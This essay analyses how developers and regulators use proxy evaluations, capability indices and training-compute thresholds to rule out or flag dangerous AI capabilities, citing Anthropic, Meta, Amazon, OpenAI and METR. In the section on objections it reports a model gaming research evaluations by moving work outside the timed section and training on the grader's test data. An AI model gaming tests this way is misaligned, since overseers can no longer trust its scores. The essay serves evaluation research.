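To rule out a danger using a proxy evaluation, a developer has to know how often a model with a low proxy score is dangerous anyway. If the proxy is used as a warning, it matters more whether the score rises early enough to leave time for fuller testing, because a false alarm leads only to extra testing.

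### The arithmetic of ruling out

The simplest way to rule out a dangerous capability is to test for a prerequisite. A model that can't operate a computer can't break into a network by itself, regardless of how the two skills correlate. But once models pass such a test, it can't help determine whether they are dangerous.

Most proxies are not strict prerequisites, so the inference depends on correlation. Put the proxy and the dangerous capability on standardized scales (average 0, standard deviation 1) and call their correlation $r$. If the two follow a joint bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution), a model with a proxy reading of $x$ has an expected capability of $rx$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ around it. The chance that the capability lies above a danger line at 1 is then

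$$P = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{1-rx}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. Take a proxy reading of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The expected capability is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.60, so the danger line is exactly one standard deviation away, and the chance of exceeding it is 16%.

| Correlation | Chance of exceeding the line at a reading of 0.5 | Reading needed to bring the chance down to 1% | Share of models below that reading |
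|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 18% | −1.04 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 16% | −0.49 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.29 | 61% |

The first row uses Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories. This is a rank correlation, so it fits the formula only roughly. At that correlation, a developer who accepts a 1% risk can clear only the weakest 15% of models, which almost never include new frontier models.

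The formula also assumes that the scatter around the expected value is the same for every model, and that large deviations are very rare. Both assumptions may fail for a model with unusual training. Suppose one model in 20 has had specialised training that raises the dangerous capability by 1.5 standard deviations without affecting the proxy. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance of exceeding the line rises from 16% to about 20%. At 0.95, it rises from 5% to 9%. The better a proxy has worked on ordinary models, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from unusual ones, and a correlation calculated from ordinary models can't reveal that risk.

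### Setting an alarm

A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 is much more useful as a warning. If a developer sets the warning threshold at the proxy's average score, it flags half of all models and catches about 96% of those above the danger line. About 69% of the flagged models are false alarms, which is acceptable if the developer can afford the follow-up test.

However, if nobody tests the models that don't set off the alarm, the developer is using the proxy to rule them out, and the stricter standard of evidence applies even if the developer calls the test an early warning. About 1% of the untested models are above the line, but the chance is nearly 5% for a model just below the alarm level.

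### Four developers' proxies

Developers' own documents contain both uses. These documents include Anthropic's system cards, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Developer | Proxy | Target | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
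| Anthropic (Mythos Preview) | Trend in a general capability index | AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Progress has sped up, but AI did not cause it |
| Meta (Code World Model) | Security questions and hacking challenges | Automated attacks on well-protected companies or popular software | No more dangerous than existing open models |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | Question sets, 40 hacking challenges, research-engineering tasks | Weapons help for non-experts, serious cyberattack, fully automated AI research | Below the thresholds and safe to release |
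| OpenAI | Automated tests with indicator levels fixed in advance | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | Fuller assessment is due |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to a pure warning system. It defines thresholds by what a model could do in the world. In cyberoffense, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI research, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. No benchmark measures either of these, so OpenAI uses automated tests as approximations and sets a score on each that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. More resource-intensive "deep dives", such as expert testing, can then check the result, and a group of senior staff weighs the evidence.

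### Comparing a new model with released ones

Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and is strong at programming for its size. Meta wanted to release the weights so that anyone could run and alter the model. It compared the model with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b, three open models that were already available.

The new model scored 63.6% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous security knowledge, and the others scored between 61.4% and 70.5%. It solved 10 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, with ten attempts at each, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the model added little to the risk from existing models and rated that risk "moderate". The model's programming strength evidently gave it no advantage in security.

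This comparison avoids having to decide what level of capability is dangerous, but when many developers use it in turn, a series of releases, each "comparable" to the one before, could add up to a large increase in risk. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and small tests can miss real improvements. With 40 challenges, for example, a model that solves 40% is hard to tell from one that solves 25%, because chance in the choice of challenges could produce the difference.

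Meta calls its tests partial proxies that leave out realistic company networks and defenders, and adds that better tools might have raised the scores. It also did not test what happens when someone retrains the model to carry out attacks, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in model development. That assumption is weak for open weights, because a developer can't recall them and only one capable person needs to retrain the model and share the result.

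### When knowledge and practical skill diverge

In Amazon's evaluation of Nova Premier, two proxies for cyber risk gave different results. The model answered more security questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better on the 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Krishna and colleagues infer that the model's greater knowledge did not make it better at carrying out attacks. A developer who had used only the questions would have seen a rise in risk that the challenges did not show.

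The safeguards make this inference uncertain. In one challenge, the model described how to build a malicious file, but a content filter stopped it before it produced the file. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training may also have limited some other attempts. The challenge score therefore reflects both inability and refusal, so it doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying skill. METR, which reviewed Amazon's tests of automated research, found a similar problem and recommended repeating some tests with the filters off.

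Outside experts sent the model 120 biology questions chosen to indicate whether it could give dangerous help. It answered 78 directly, and those answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. The experts concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing Amazon's biological threshold.

If an ability is necessary for a danger, a model without it doesn't pose that danger. Nova Premier had the ability, but because the ability isn't sufficient, having it doesn't settle whether the model was dangerous. To conclude that the model was safe, Amazon needed separate evidence that some other requirement was missing, and the low completeness scores are only weak evidence of that. However, the laboratory trial with novices showed that a model can answer written questions very well and still give limited practical help.

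### Anthropic's index as a test for research acceleration

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The company at first ruled this out by testing models on a set of research-engineering tasks. It reasoned that a model that failed them lacked skills probably needed to speed up progress.

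By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, models had saturated most of the autonomy tests, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Mythos Preview then exceeded the level equivalent to eight hours of human work on every task.

For that model, Anthropic introduced a different proxy, the trend in its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic calls the trend a "rule-out measure" because AI can't be speeding up its models' improvement if they aren't improving faster than before. If they are improving faster, the company has to investigate why.

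The first half of that argument assumes that progress from other sources stays steady. If human-led research slowed, AI could contribute more and more while the overall trend stayed straight. Anthropic claims only that it could be "reasonably sure" in such a case, which seems fair as long as research spending keeps growing.

In the event, the measure did not rule anything out. The recent trend was at least 1.86 times as steep as the earlier one. Anthropic therefore turned to other evidence:

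- Staff who had worked on the main advances said that AI models had given them little help.
- The trend up to Mythos Preview could reflect only the help of earlier models, since its own contribution would come later.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when the company checked them.

Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic judged that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or about 40-fold, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power $e$, then $40^e = 2$, which makes $e$ about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of $4^{0.19}$, or about 1.3.

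The exponent is the most important number in this calculation, and outsiders can't check it. They can't check the interviews either, because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic says the biggest factor in its decision was daily experience with the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers. So the proxy led to an investigation, as a warning should, and staff judgement then determined the decision.

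### How precise the index is

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, and few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as saying that the index had been rising by about 13.6 points per year before Mythos Preview.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports an index of 162.1 with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. That interval is 9.3 points wide, or about eight months of progress at the earlier rate. In August, an unreleased model scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, although Anthropic called the new model a noticeable improvement for internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi suspects that the index understates the difference. A 1.5-point gap is well within the error, so the index can't show whether he is right.

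Averaging over many models gives a more reliable trend than any single score, and METR later used the index this way with far more data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

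Anthropic's threshold concerns only the acceleration that AI causes. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, the factor is about 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 for the ends of the interval, so the measurement can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, even if the 80% is correct.

People who accept METR's figures still disagree about what follows from them. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. After METR's report, thezvi quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he also objects to Anthropic's decision that its next model did not meet the threshold, though he notes that METR's estimate is for a later internal model. ETV Bharat reports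 that McCandlish of Anthropic has promised an analysis of where the company stands under its own policy.

The estimate also depended on which models were included. Adding unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who applied the same method only to public models would have had older evidence than the company.

### Training compute as a proxy in law

Legislators use a cruder proxy, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. The European Commission can also apply the same requirements to a model below the threshold, using criteria that include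 benchmark results and number of users.

California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, counting fine-tuning as well as the original training. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used $10^{26}$ but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold was sensible because a small model can be dangerous if all its training concerns one subject.

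In all three, crossing the threshold triggers testing or disclosure duties, so compute serves as a warning. Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when no capability test is possible. It is also hard to change by adjusting a model's answers.

But the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. Suppose that each year, better methods let developers reach the same capability with a third of the compute needed the year before. A model that needed $10^{25}$ operations would need only about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ two years later, far below the EU's threshold. Training compute also leaves out what a model gains from reasoning for longer when it answers. Infobae reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration it found at Anthropic, so a regulator who watched only compute would have missed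 it.

These weaknesses matter less for flagging the largest models than for clearing smaller ones. A law that imposes duties only above a compute threshold also exempts every model below it, so legislators are using low compute to rule out risk, whether or not they describe it that way. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but someone has to notice those models first.

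### Whether safety benchmarks add information

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety measure anything beyond general capability. They gave each of a range of models a single capability score, the first principal component of its results on ordinary benchmarks, and correlated these scores with the models' scores on the safety benchmarks.

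Many of these correlations were high, including the one for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a more capable model, see its "safety" scores rise and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this practice "safetywashing" in their title. They recommended that safety research concentrate on properties that researchers can separate from capability in the data.

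A safety test that correlates highly with capability can add little information beyond what capability scores already provide. If the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety test's scores. If measurement noise accounts for another 10%, at most 9% can reflect anything specific to safety.

Desai and colleagues' result for the bias test BBQ shows that the problem has persisted. Safety labels on benchmarks therefore still need checking, and a correlation table is an easy first check.

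If scores on a test of dangerous knowledge rise with general capability, that is no reason to discard the test, because the danger may really be growing. The correlation does make it worth asking what the test adds to the general index. The most useful dangerous-capability test would sometimes give a different result from the index and turn out to be right, as the exploit tests did for Mythos Preview.

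### Objections to proxies, and replies

Saturation is the most immediate practical problem, and it led Anthropic to drop CyberGym from its Opus 5 evaluation. Defenders of indices reply that combining many tests lets an index keep measuring improvement after some of the tests saturate, but this works only if someone keeps adding harder ones. Anthropic's error bars suggest that harder tests aren't being added fast enough.

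Training can also change a proxy without changing the capability it is meant to indicate. Mythos Preview found two ways to cheat on Anthropic's research tasks. When asked to speed up training code, it moved the work outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic checked the records of the attempts and excluded the invalid ones.

Cheating of this kind raises the score, so it makes evaluators less likely to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. Training that lowers the score is more dangerous. A developer could remove the facts that a multiple-choice test covers, but a model with a search tool could look them up again. Private tests make this harder to do, whether by accident or on purpose, and Meta used some in both its security and biology assessments. Testing the model with access to reference material protects better,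 since a real user would work that way.

Specialisation is a harder problem, because training a model for one capability and not the other breaks the relationship between them. Developers can reply that they know what they trained a model to do, and so know when to distrust the proxy, but regulators and outside researchers usually lack that knowledge. Anthropic described the training of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in nearly identical terms, yet the two models' cyber skills were very different, which suggests that even a developer's intentions are an unreliable guide.

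### When to keep the direct test

Whether to run a direct test depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose that a proxy leaves a chance $p$ that the model is dangerous, that a direct test would detect the danger with probability $s$, and that detecting it would prevent a loss $L$. The test is worth its cost $c$ if

$$p \, s \, L > c$$

If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and a test has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, a test costing $40,000, roughly the bill for model access in the CyberGym study, pays for itself if it could prevent a loss of more than $1 million. A serious cyberattack can easily cost more than that, and an epidemic would cost vastly more. For dangers of that size, a proxy with a 5% miss rate is a poor reason to skip even an expensive test, though it may help evaluators decide which models to test first.

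Developers can avoid repeating a full evaluation for every model by testing their strongest one thoroughly and treating the result as an upper limit for weaker ones. Anthropic did this for automated research with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 155.5 on the company's index, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. These scores were based on 11 benchmarks instead of the usual 25. The approach only requires the models to be ranked correctly, but it fails if the lower-ranked model is better at the skill being assessed. The gap between index scores is also a poor guide to differences in specific skills. Mythos Preview scored less than three points higher than Opus 4.8 but produced about eight times as many working Firefox exploits.

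A direct test can reveal differences that automated tests miss, as Anthropic's biology tests of Opus 5 show. On the automated tests, the model matched or slightly beat Mythos 5. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project by itself and deliver 30 designs for proteins that bind to GDF-8, a muscle-regulating protein, but not to the closely related GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 had two attempts with different settings. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up on distinguishing between the two proteins, and in the other it delivered none.

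Anthropic took this as evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model and fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, which concerns replacing scarce human experts. Three runs can show that the automated tests may have missed something important, but they are weak evidence for ruling out a danger. Opus 5 failed mainly because it kept checking its own work instead of producing designs, and a user might get past that habit with a better prompt or a few more attempts.
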